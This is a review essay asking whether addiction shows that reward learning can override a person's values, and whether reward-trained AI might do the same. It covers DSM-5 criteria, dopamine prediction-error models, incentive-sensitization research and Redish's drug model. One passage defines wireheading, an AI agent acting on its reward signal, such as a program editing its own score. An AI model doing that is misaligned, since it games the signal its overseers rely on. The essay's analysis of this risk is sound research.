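# Addiction as a test of whether reward can override what an agent values

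## The question and the terms it depends on

Addiction is continued drug use despite serious harm, typically with craving and failed attempts to stop. Psychiatrists, neuroscientists and philosophers have long studied it. AI researchers took it up more recently because it looks like a case in which a learning system (the human brain) ends up putting the signal it learns from ahead of what the person cares about.

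*Pleasure and Addiction* (Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, 2013) reports on interviews with 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. One of them liked the feeling at first but stopped liking it once addicted. This person "always wanted to quit" for that reason, but kept using. We usually explain what people do by what they enjoy or what they think best, and neither seems to explain why this person kept using.

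A tempting reading is that the drug has captured the brain's reward system, which now drives the person against their own values, and that an AI trained by reward could go the same way. That reading contains five separate claims:

1. The brain's reward system drives the drug use. How good the drug is, or how good the person judges it to be, does not.
2. This drive defeats the person's choice, so the use is not simply a choice.
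3. The use runs against what the person values.
4. The person is therefore a reinforcement learner pursuing reward against their own values.
5. An AI trained by reward is liable to do the same.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Even if the reward system drives the use and the person hates it, it doesn't follow that the person wants reward itself. Someone who craves whisky wants whisky, and may never have heard of dopamine. AI systems also differ from people in how they learn and what they can access, so claim 5 needs its own evidence even if claim 4 is true.

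### Who counts as addicted

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, has no diagnosis called drug addiction. It has "substance use disorder", with eleven criteria, which UCSF's *What is Substance Use Disorder* sorts into four groups:

- **Impaired control:** using more, or for longer, than intended; wanting to cut down or stop and failing; spending a lot of time on using or recovering; craving.
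- **Social impairment:** neglecting responsibilities at home, work or school; using despite trouble with friends and family; giving up activities that once mattered.
- **Risky use:** using in dangerous situations; carrying on although the drug causes or worsens health problems.
- **Pharmacological signs:** tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal symptoms.

Anyone who meets two or more criteria within twelve months can receive a diagnosis of substance use disorder. The disorder is mild with two or three criteria, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. People often reserve "addiction" for severe cases, according to *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders*.

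The previous edition of the DSM separated "abuse" from "dependence". *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* (Hasin and colleagues, 2013) explains why the manual's work group merged them. Across 39 articles, with over 200,000 participants, the criteria for both appeared to measure a single underlying condition. The group dropped legal problems, the one criterion that did not fit. It had weaker grounds for adding craving, which fitted well with the other criteria but brought an equivocal statistical benefit. The group added it because craving might become a target for biological treatments.

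A diagnosis doesn't show whether any of the five claims is true. None of the eleven criteria mentions pleasure. Only two, using more than intended and failing to cut down, directly record a conflict between drug use and the person's own intentions. Someone could meet six of the other nine and count as a severe case without any such conflict.

The interviewee who always wanted to quit is also not a typical drug user. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, while under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Kennett and colleagues worry that theorists who call addiction a disease and those who call it a choice may be using the word "addict" for different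 people. I expect this explains some of the disagreement over claim 2.

### Reinforcement learning and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. In each situation, or "state", the learner takes an action and receives a number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on states. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar states. For example, a backgammon program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training uses that number to change the program, but the program need not represent the number at all, let alone prefer it to winning.

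Reward in this sense is not pleasure, and it is not necessarily what the learner is trying to get. This makes the idea hard to apply to people. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in us. It should be simple enough to match the innate signals that update the brain, but also something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. Claim 4 depends on one thing meeting both demands.

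Some theorists of choice use "reward" more loosely, holding that people always pick the option with the greatest expected reward. Kennett and colleagues object that if every action aims at reward by definition, then "drug users seek reward" means only that something motivated them, and no observation could count against the claim.

Many reinforcement learners learn from surprise about reward more than from reward as such. The idea came from animal experiments, whose history Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, retell. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, and then presented a second cue together with it. The rats did not learn about the second cue, although the outcome followed it just as closely. Psychologists call this blocking. It suggests that an outcome teaches only so far as it is unexpected, and in the 1980s Richard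 Sutton and Andrew Barto built that principle into an algorithm called temporal difference learning. Its central quantity is the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the learner's forecast, in state s, of the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. The learner then receives reward r and arrives in a new state, s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the forecast at s′ counts now. If δ is positive, things have gone better than forecast and the learner raises V(s) by a fraction of δ; if δ is negative, it lowers V(s).

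Suppose a light comes on, a sip of juice worth 10 follows one step later, and nothing happens after that. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose the animal's forecast at the light is still only 4. When the juice arrives, the prediction error is δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 6. If the animal corrects its forecast by half the error each time, the forecast rises to 7, then 8.5, and eventually approaches 10, where the juice produces no error because 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If nothing predicts when the light will come on, the forecast just before it is about 0, so the light now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

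### What dopamine has to do with it

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave roughly like δ. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from macaques with the algorithm. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Other groups have replicated the pattern in different tasks and species. Causal evidence comes from a blocking experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

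Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, trained mice with artificial dopamine stimulation instead of a natural reward. The mice smelled an odour, and on three quarters of the trials the researchers then used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. Over training, the odour itself began to trigger dopamine release, and release dipped when the expected stimulation did not come. The effects were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water, but an artificial burst of dopamine was enough to produce this pattern without giving the animal anything it needed, so a drug could plausibly do the same.

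The match between dopamine activity and δ is imperfect. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the activity of many of them looks nothing like δ. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected. The classical version of the theory does not predict this, although Dudhabhate and Costa note that a modest change to the model can accommodate it. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) adds evidence that dopamine matters for learning about events that involve no reward.

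Dopamine is also easily confused with reward or pleasure. In the equation, it corresponds to the prediction error δ, not the reward r. Robinson and Berridge argue that dopamine mediates "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue on attention and action, but does not change "liking", the pleasure of consuming the reward.

AI researchers say an agent is wireheading when it acts on the reward signal, or on whatever measures it, instead of on the things the signal was meant to track. A program that edits its own score is an example. The term recalls the self-stimulation studies of James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats worked for electrical current to their own brains. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* counts those studies among the early evidence that dopamine neurons are involved in reward. A drug that raises dopamine without providing food or company looks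 like a chemical version of that stimulation, but this leaves open whether the person who takes it is aiming at the signal.

### Three things "value" can mean

The value V(s) in the equation is a forecast of reward. When people say that addiction runs against someone's values, they use the word in a different sense, and they could mean any of three things.

An acted-on value is anything that regularly steers an agent's decisions in some kind of situation. The agent need not approve of it or even know about it. A second category is what a person enjoys. A third is professed values, which are what a person says, on reflection, that they care about and want to guide their life. Kennett and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions with the words wanting, liking and valuing. They borrow their definition of valuing from the philosopher Gary Watson, who defines a person's values as the considerations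 they would put forward, "in a cool and non-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson's point was that these considerations can differ from what moves the person to act.

Wanting, liking and judgment can conflict in different ways. Someone on a diet who eats chocolate wants it and likes it but judges it better not to eat it, which is ordinary weakness of will. The person who no longer liked the drug and always wanted to quit still wanted the drug, despite neither liking it nor thinking it best to use it. Another interviewee fits neither description. This person said "I love using" and would still be doing it if not for everything that came with it.

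Whether claim 3 is true therefore depends on what "values" means. If a person's values are whatever regularly steers their decisions, the claim is plainly false in one respect, because the drug is then one of the addicted person's strong values. It may conflict with their other values, but most people have values that conflict with each other. If a person's values are the ones they profess, the claim could well be true of many people, provided that what they say about themselves is honest and stable enough to rely on.

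### Shard theory, and why addiction is a problem for it

Shard theory, proposed in 2022 by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), is an account of where the values people act on come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the research centre CHAI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, the person develops a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby. In this theory, a person's values are a large collection of such shards, each bound to its own contexts. Turner argues that reward's role in building the shards does not make reward their goal. *When is reward ever the optimization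 target* cites the writer Gwern for the opposing view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, asks why so few people take heroin all the time, given that they know how powerfully it acts on the brain's reward circuitry. Udell suggests that people foresee that heroin would strengthen a drug-seeking shard, and that a life organised around that shard would serve none of their other values. Those other values therefore lead them to avoid heroin while they still can. Udell argues that this caution would be inexplicable if people were after reward.

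Addiction is the obvious counterexample. People who become addicted also have friends, work and plans, so they presumably have the same kind of varied, context-bound values as everyone else, but those values did not protect them. Udell suggests that a drinker who alternates between binges and careful avoidance of the bar may have an "alcoholic shard". The other shards hold it in check by steering the drinker away from anything to do with alcohol, until some reminder activates it and it takes over. This agrees with Robinson and Berridge's report that drug cues can set off intense urges long after a person has stopped using.

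But I don't think this account resolves the difficulty for shard theory yet. It describes a struggle between shards but doesn't explain in advance why one grows strong enough to beat the rest, or why this happens in some people and not in others. Foresight about the first dose also can't be the only thing that protects people from addiction, because on Robinson and Berridge's figures, 60 to 75% of those who try heroin never become addicted.

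## Wanting a drug without liking it more

According to Claim 1, addictive drug use results from the brain's reward system, not from how good the drug is or how good the person judges it to be. The most developed case for this claim is the incentive-sensitization theory, which University of Michigan psychologists Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993.

Robinson and Berridge proposed that drugs can make a person "want" them more without becoming more enjoyable. Most researchers at the time thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. Neither explanation is complete, because people become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many people also relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal has ended.

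### "Wanting", "liking" and considered desire

The technical name for "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue, is incentive salience. It comes in bursts, typically when someone encounters a cue, such as a familiar bar or a lighter, or vividly imagines taking the drug. Stress or excitement can make a burst stronger. The cue itself becomes attractive. Rats will chew a metal object that signals sugar, and Robinson and Berridge mention drug users who "chase ghosts", seeking out pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. "Wanting" can also influence people's behavior without their noticing it.

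"Liking" is the pleasure of consuming a reward. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* separates it from anticipatory pleasure, the pleasure that a person expects beforehand. A smoker may expect to enjoy a cigarette and then find it stale.

A considered desire, which Berridge calls cognitive wanting in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, rests on a person's beliefs about what an action will bring and whether that is worth having. It draws on memories and expectations, and it depends less on the mesolimbic dopamine system, the pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring regions. Considered desire and "wanting" normally point the same way, and "wanting" then makes a plan more urgent. But they can conflict, as when a dieter eats chocolate. *The Addict in Us all* describes cravings for sugar as insulated from beliefs about what would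 be good.

So claim 1 depends on two gaps, one between "wanting" and "liking" and one between "wanting" and considered desire. Nearly all the experiments measure only the first, since a rat can't report what it thinks best.

### The theory

The theory has three premises:

1. Repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug makes the mesolimbic dopamine system of some people more reactive to the drug and its cues. This is sensitization.
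2. The change lasts for months or years after the person stops using.
3. Dopamine carries "wanting" and not "liking".

If all three claims are true, a vulnerable person who keeps using a drug will feel a stronger and stronger pull whenever they encounter cues they associate with it, whether or not they enjoy it more. The pull will also outlast withdrawal, which would explain why some people relapse long afterward. But Robinson and Berridge think many people use drugs to fit in, for pleasure or to relieve distress, never become sensitized, and can stop if they choose to.

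In the prediction-error account, dopamine affects behaviour by changing what an animal learns. If dopamine also carries "wanting", as in Premise 3, a surge of it can strengthen a cue's pull at once, with no new learning. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* builds this possibility into a formal model.

### Do drugs sensitize the dopamine system?

Researchers first found sensitization in the way drugs affect movement. *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2000) describes an experiment with rats that had dopamine damage on one side of the brain. Amphetamine makes such rats turn in circles, so the number of turns roughly measures the drug's effect. Over ten sessions, three or four days apart, the same dose produced more and more turning. The experimenters then gave a smaller dose to these rats and to others that had only received saline. Those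 that had already received amphetamine turned more, whereas tolerance would have made them turn less.

Some rats sensitize quickly and others hardly at all, depending on their genes, hormones and exposure to stress. Rats also become more sensitized when they can take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them, which is closer to how people use it, than when they have continuous access for six hours a day. The binges also lead to a stronger dopamine response and stronger motivation to get the drug. These effects matter because turning in circles, a common sign of sensitization in rats, is weak evidence of craving.

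The evidence in people is less clear because brain scan findings conflict. Some studies find that addicted people have fewer D2 dopamine receptors, and Volkow and colleagues have argued that drugs leave the reward system less responsive. Robinson and Berridge reply that the receptor loss could be a consequence of addiction, caused by heavy drug use, and that some studies find no loss. They also argue that the setting of a scan matters. Cocaine users showed a sensitized dopamine response when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. Similarly, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

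That reply is plausible, but it makes the premise harder to refute, since anyone can blame a negative scan on the laboratory. Positive scans have a problem too, because researchers often look for "wanting" by showing people pictures and recording the brain's response. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* points out that a photograph of food that predicts nothing during the task may not produce the state of anticipation that dopamine is supposed to carry. The same could be true of a photograph of cocaine.

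### Rats that "like" sugar but won't pursue it

The claim that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure began with experiments on how rats react to tastes. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, so an experimenter can score how much a rat "likes" a taste without making the rat do anything to get it. Robinson and Berridge at first shared the common view that dopamine produces pleasure. They expected drugs that block dopamine receptors to weaken the lip-licking, but the drugs had no such effect.

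Experimenters then destroyed the dopamine pathways with a toxin. In some rats, the toxin removed 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, a nearby region involved in action. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed normal "liking" reactions. The reactions could still change. After learning an aversion to the sweet taste, the rats gaped at it, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their "liking" of a different sweet taste.

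Dopamine also matters for movement, so a rat with almost none may be not only unmotivated but also unable to act. In the reverse experiment, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their "liking" reactions to it. If these facial reactions measure pleasure, dopamine affects how hard a rat tries to get food but not how much it enjoys the food.

### Rats that seek out a shock

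On this theory, addiction is more like the opposite condition, in which an animal "wants" something more than it "likes" it. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) produced an extreme version in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. Whenever a rat approached an electrified rod, they used a laser to stimulate its central amygdala, a region that receives dopamine and helps give events their motivational importance. The laser worked through optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light.

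Rats normally touch a shock rod once or twice and then avoid it. These rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly despite the shocks, and climbed over an obstacle to reach it. Other rats could choose between sugar and cocaine. They pursued whichever came with the laser and ignored the other.

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used the same method to find out which neurons are responsible. In one group of rats, the light activated all types of neuron in the central amygdala. In another, it activated only neurons with D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor. Control rats had the same surgery, but their neurons did not respond to light. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, so a rat could easily avoid it. The laser came on when a rat was within 2 cm of the rod, and touching the rod gave a mild shock. A session lasted 20 minutes or until the rat had taken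 20 shocks.

Over the first three days, control rats took an average of 1.75 shocks per session, while rats in both stimulated groups took about 14. By the third day, most control rats were avoiding the rod. In the first session, control rats spent about two minutes kicking bedding towards the rod, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat, while the stimulated rats spent about 13 seconds.

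Nguyen and Berridge then hid the rod behind an opaque barrier the size of a shoebox. Rats with stimulation of all neuron types climbed over it and took a shock about 12 times per session, the D1 group about 10 times, and the controls 1.4 times. The stimulated rats also sought out sounds and smells they had learned to associate with the rod. Stimulating neurons with D2 receptors, or neurons that release a stress-related chemical called CRF, produced no attraction, but those tests used only four and eight rats respectively.

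The shocks seem to have hurt even with the stimulation. The rats still often flinched, and on the fourth day, when the laser stayed off, they began to avoid the rod almost immediately, taking only two or three shocks on average. When the laser returned on the fifth day, the average rose back to about 11.

Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the stimulation felt good. They let the rats switch on the laser by poking their noses into a hole or touching a spout, with no rod present. Nearly 40% of the rats with stimulation of all neuron types, and about 20% of the D1 group, never worked for the laser. Those rats still touched the shock rod almost as often as the others in the first three days. Any rat could also have received the laser without a shock by sitting near the rod without touching it, and none did.

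This does not entirely rule out the explanation that the rats accepted the shocks to get the laser stimulation. The rats that worked for the laser tended to take more shocks than the rats that did not. On the fifth day, for example, in the group with stimulation of all neuron types, the rats that worked for the laser took about 16 shocks on average and the others took about 10. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 11 rats across both groups refused to work for the laser, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Nguyen and Berridge acknowledge that a desire for the stimulation may have added to the attraction in some rats.

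The experiment shows that a brain can produce a strong attraction to something that gives no apparent pleasure. It is weaker evidence about addiction, because the attraction collapsed as soon as the stimulation stopped, whereas drugs, according to the theory, leave a lasting change. Nguyen and Berridge also suggest that the rats may have "wanted" the rod itself, which had become attractive, and not the shocks it gave.

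### Changing dopamine in people

Evidence from people with low dopamine matches the taste experiments. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients are often apathetic about food and other rewards, but their ratings of how pleasant sugar or a milkshake tastes are normal.

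Results with cocaine are less clear-cut. Robinson and Berridge's 2000 review describes a study by Haney and colleagues of pergolide, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. Pergolide weakened the "high" that users got from cocaine and raised their ratings of "I want cocaine", but they took as much cocaine as before. Robinson and Berridge cite this as evidence that pleasure does not control drug-taking. The users' ratings of wanting did not track their drug-taking either, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such ratings to measure "wanting".

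Medication for Parkinson's disease comes closer to testing what happens when dopamine activity rises. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate D2 and D3 dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which in some patients become compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

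Other patients crave the medication itself. They take far more than the prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Researchers initially assumed that patients craved it only as it wore off. Later studies found that the craving can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, which is hard to explain as an attempt to escape withdrawal.

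Evans and colleagues (2006) measured how much dopamine L-dopa released in the brains of such patients. According to Robinson and Berridge, patients who released more dopamine reported wanting the drug more compulsively but not liking it more. This is a correlation, but a causal reading is more plausible because, in the wider group of patients, the urges begin after a doctor prescribes the drug for stiffness and tremor. The main reservation is that these patients have a damaged dopamine system, which may respond differently from a healthy one. Many of them also don't develop such urges, so the drugs must act together with some vulnerability that varies between people.

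### Ten years of drinking

Neither the rats nor the Parkinson's patients show how an ordinary addiction develops. King, Vena, Hasin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, followed 190 young adult drinkers in Chicago for ten years. At the start, and again after five and ten years, the participants visited a laboratory twice, drinking alcohol on one visit and a placebo on the other without knowing which was which. Over the next three hours, they repeatedly answered two questions by marking a 100-millimetre line: "do you LIKE the effect you are feeling now?" and "would you like MORE of what you consumed, right now?" The researchers subtracted each person's placebo answers from their alcohol answers.

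After ten years, 39 participants (21%) met the criteria for alcohol use disorder. Their ratings of wanting had risen compared with everyone else's (p = 0.001). Their ratings of liking were higher than other people's from the start and stayed high, rising somewhat but not statistically significantly (p = 0.104). King and colleagues describe this as the first support for the theory from a study that tested the same people repeatedly over many years.

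The support is weaker than it looks because King and colleagues report a separate test for each rating. They found a significant rise in wanting and a non-significant rise in liking, but showing that wanting rose more would require comparing the two increases directly. Their model puts the increase in wanting at about twice the increase in liking, with a wide margin of error around both figures. The data suggest a growing gap, but the two could also have risen by similar amounts.

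The sample was also fairly healthy. Of the 39 people with the disorder, 20 had a mild form and only nine a severe one. In *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, a commentary on the study, Ray, Green and Grodin (2021) note that the participants were well educated, mostly White, and on average not depressed. They accept that the results support incentive sensitization in some drinkers. But the sample included few people with more severe addictions, so they think it is premature to reject the rival view that such people drink mainly to escape withdrawal and negative moods.

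Another of the study's findings counts against part of claim 1. The people who reported the most stimulation, liking and wanting on their first visit were the most likely to have alcohol use disorder ten years later. The correlation between early liking and later heavy drinking was weak (0.19), but the finding suggests that how good alcohol feels has some bearing on who becomes addicted to it.

### Many addicted people still enjoy the drug

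Robinson and Berridge's theory does not require addicted people to stop enjoying their drug, but some critics think it fails because many still do enjoy it. One critic they quote says that few human studies have looked for a loss of pleasure and that those few do not appear to support it. Robinson and Berridge agree, and point out that they said much the same in 1993. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their original paper showed liking declining moderately. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who thought that people raise their doses because the pleasure fades. People might equally raise their doses because tolerance to a drug's unpleasant effects lets them take more.

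The theory requires only that "wanting" grows out of proportion to "liking". An addicted person might enjoy the drug less than before, or just as much. This answers the objection, and the interviewee who said "I love using" is not a counterexample. It also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to measure a change in the gap between "wanting" and "liking", which are both difficult to measure.

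Ratings are an imprecise measure of the pull that the theory describes, which cues set off, sometimes without the person noticing. King and colleagues asked people who had just had a drink whether they would like more. The answer may depend on the pull, but also on how much someone is enjoying themselves and whether they have to be up early. A low rating could hide a strong pull that the person has decided to resist. Some researchers have therefore looked at behaviour as well. In one study that Robinson and Berridge cite, heroin users whose attention was more easily caught by heroin cues were more likely to relapse within three months. In other experiments, some users worked for doses that they took to be placebo.

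Treatments could provide better evidence. A treatment that reduced the urge to use a drug but left the pleasure of using it intact would strongly support a split between wanting and liking. *Ketamine can reduce harmful drinking by pharmacologically rewriting drinking memories* reports a trial that measured both. The researchers prompted one group of harmful drinkers to recall memories of drinking and then gave them ketamine. Nine days after their first test, these drinkers had less urge to drink a beer in front of them and less urge to have more after drinking it. They also enjoyed the beer less. The comparison groups showed no such changes.

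This treatment reduced both the urge to drink and the enjoyment of drinking. That is compatible with incentive-sensitization theory, because ketamine could affect both processes, as a treatment that works on memories might well do. But the trial provides no evidence that the two can separate in drinkers, and its results fit equally well with the view that people want a drink because they expect to like it.

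### Does "wanting" just follow value?

Rolls (2025) defends a general version of that view in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, and argues that normally "we want because we like". On this account, the brain assigns a value to a reward, and that value makes us both work for the reward and enjoy it when it arrives. Suppose there is a 50% chance of getting fruit juice with a value of 1. The motivation to get it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 before the outcome is known, and the pleasure afterwards is 1 if the juice arrives and 0 if it does not. Wanting and liking differ in size here only because they occur at different times.

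Rolls points out that people's ratings of how pleasant a food is closely match whether they then eat it, and offers other explanations for the apparent exceptions. Facial reactions to taste may be brainstem reflexes that have little to do with how rewarding a food is, since they occur even in animals that have only the brainstem left to control behaviour. After long training, an action can also become a habit that a cue triggers regardless of the reward's current value. An animal that keeps pressing a lever for food after it has eaten its fill may therefore be repeating a learned response, rather than "wanting" food that it no longer "likes".

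Berridge and Rolls disagree about whether the experiments have really separated "liking" from "wanting". But Berridge also holds that the two usually happen together in human life, and Rolls accepts that incentive salience contributes to addiction.

Facial reactions may be reflexes, so they aren't sufficient evidence on their own. But the rats without dopamine reversed their reaction to a sweet taste after learning to dislike it, so their faces reflected more than the taste itself. The Parkinson's patients also gave normal verbal ratings, which a brainstem reflex can't explain.

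Habit explains some results better than others. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* cites studies in which people who had had their fill of M&Ms or cigarettes consumed more when they saw cues for them. Either habit or "wanting" could explain that. Habit is much less likely to explain why rats climbed over a barrier they had never encountered to reach a shock rod. It also can't fully explain the behavior of people who have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase, often in new circumstances each day.

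Experiments with uncertain rewards raise another difficulty for the idea that motivation follows value. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue that predicts a reward only half the time attracts rats more strongly than a cue that always predicts it. On Rolls's formula, the uncertain cue should have half the motivational value of the certain one. Rolls could reply that attraction to a cue is a conditioned response, separate from the choice to pursue a reward, but much of the addiction theory at issue here concerns that kind of attraction.

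### How much of claim 1 survives

There is good evidence that the dopamine system contributes to the pull of drugs and that this pull can exceed the pleasure they give. The taste experiments, the studies that suppressed dopamine in people and the side effects of Parkinson's medication all support this, and they have different weaknesses. The evidence that drugs cause a lasting increase in "wanting" is good in rats but less certain in people. Human brain scan results conflict, and the best long-term study did not directly test whether the gap between "wanting" and liking had grown.

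The other part of claim 1, that how good the drug is does not drive its use, is too strong. Early enjoyment of alcohol predicted later alcohol use disorder, and many addicted people still enjoy what they take. Robinson and Berridge themselves accept that relief from distress and withdrawal also motivates drug use. Such relief often gives people a reason to judge the next dose worth having.

A more modest version of claim 1 is therefore more plausible: in some people, repeated drug use increases the pull of the drug by more than its pleasure can explain. Most of this evidence compares "wanting" with "liking", so it doesn't show how often the pull also goes against what the person thinks best. It also doesn't show what proportion of addicted people the modest version describes.

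## How drugs distort learning from reward

Even the modest version of claim 1 does not specify what goes wrong in the learner. A brain that learns from reward could overestimate what a drug is worth. It could estimate the drug's worth correctly but respond too strongly to cues associated with it. The drug could change the body so that the person does need it, or repetition could turn drug use into a habit that no longer depends on what the drug is worth. Researchers have modelled all four faults, but not all of them amount to pursuing reward, which claim 4 requires.

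### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Normally the prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes expected, and learning stops. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen if a drug prevented this. Cocaine and many other drugs raise dopamine by acting on the brain's chemistry, so Redish assumed that each dose adds an amount D to the error, however well the learner has predicted the drug:

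δ = max{γ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

R is the drug's ordinary reward, and "max" means the learner uses the larger of the two expressions. Redish discounts both R and the later forecast V(s′), and does so more heavily when the delay is longer.

Suppose a natural reward and a drug are both worth 10, nothing follows either of them, and there is no discounting. Let D be 2, and let the learner correct its forecast by a tenth of the error each time. The forecast for the natural reward rises from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and levels off at 10. The forecast for the drug rises faster and passes 10 on the eighteenth use. After that the error stays at 2, so the forecast rises by 0.2 with every use. By the 68th use it has passed 20, although the drug is still worth 10.

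The forecast grows without limit only because the "max" keeps the error from ever falling below D. If the drug simply added 2 to the error, the forecast would settle at 12, where 10 − 12 + 2 = 0, and the learner would treat the drug as a slightly better natural reward.

Redish thinks it highly unlikely that value grows without limit in a real brain, because the brain compensates for the effects of drugs. In another simulation, each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%. The values stayed finite, and the simulated agents behaved much as before.

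The model does not need to assume sensitization to explain why addiction develops gradually. People first take the drug for its ordinary reward, R, and the effect of D builds up over many uses. The simulated agents still responded to costs and alternatives. They took less of the drug as its price rose, but their drug use fell only about half as steeply as their use of natural rewards. The model predicts that this response to price weakens further with experience.

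It also predicts that an experienced user's dopamine will rise twice, once at the cue and again at the drug itself. Phillips and colleagues had already seen both rises in rats trained with cocaine. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021), a later review, reports that other researchers confirmed the double rise but found the two parts in different subregions of the nucleus accumbens.

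### Do drugs escape blocking?

The riskiest prediction is that blocking should not occur with drugs. In blocking, an animal learns nothing about a new cue because an older cue already predicts the outcome. Positive prediction errors drive learning, so if a drug always produces one, animals should keep associating the drug with every new cue that comes with it. That might explain why so many ordinary objects and places can set off craving.

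Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found normal blocking in rats. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to make dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts of dopamine activity that seem to carry the prediction error.

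Jaffe and colleagues gave some rats food and others nicotine infusions. For ten days, half of each group received the reward together with a light or a tone, while the other half received the cue and the reward at separate times. For the next four days, every rat received the reward together with a second cue. The researchers then let the rats press two levers, one of which turned on the second cue.

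Rats trained with food made 59% of their presses on that lever if the first cue had already predicted food, and 69% if it had not, so the first cue had blocked some of the learning. Rats trained with nicotine made 57% of their presses on it if the first cue had already predicted nicotine and 55% if it had not, which shows no blocking.

This is weak support for Redish. The nicotine rats learned little about the second cue in either condition, so there was hardly any learning to block. A direct comparison of blocking between food and nicotine also found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.08).

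Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, and the drop was not significant. The eight strongest responders to food dropped significantly, from 92% to 66%. With only seven nicotine rats, the study could easily have missed a real drop.

Redish's 2021 review cites the result as support for a narrower claim, that the model describes only the minority of animals that overvalue the drug. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since most people who try drugs don't become addicted. But the review overstates the evidence when it describes the strong responders as showing blocking with food but not with nicotine. Each rat received only one of the two.

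### Other problems for runaway value

Some experiments tested more directly whether a drug's value keeps growing. Redish describes one by Marks and colleagues (2010), who trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The results did not fit Redish's formula, under which the remaining lever should still have gained value because every dose produces a positive error.

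Rats often prefer other rewards to cocaine. They work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, but most choose saccharin when they can have only one. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes cocaine's relative value as surprisingly low in the large majority of rats.

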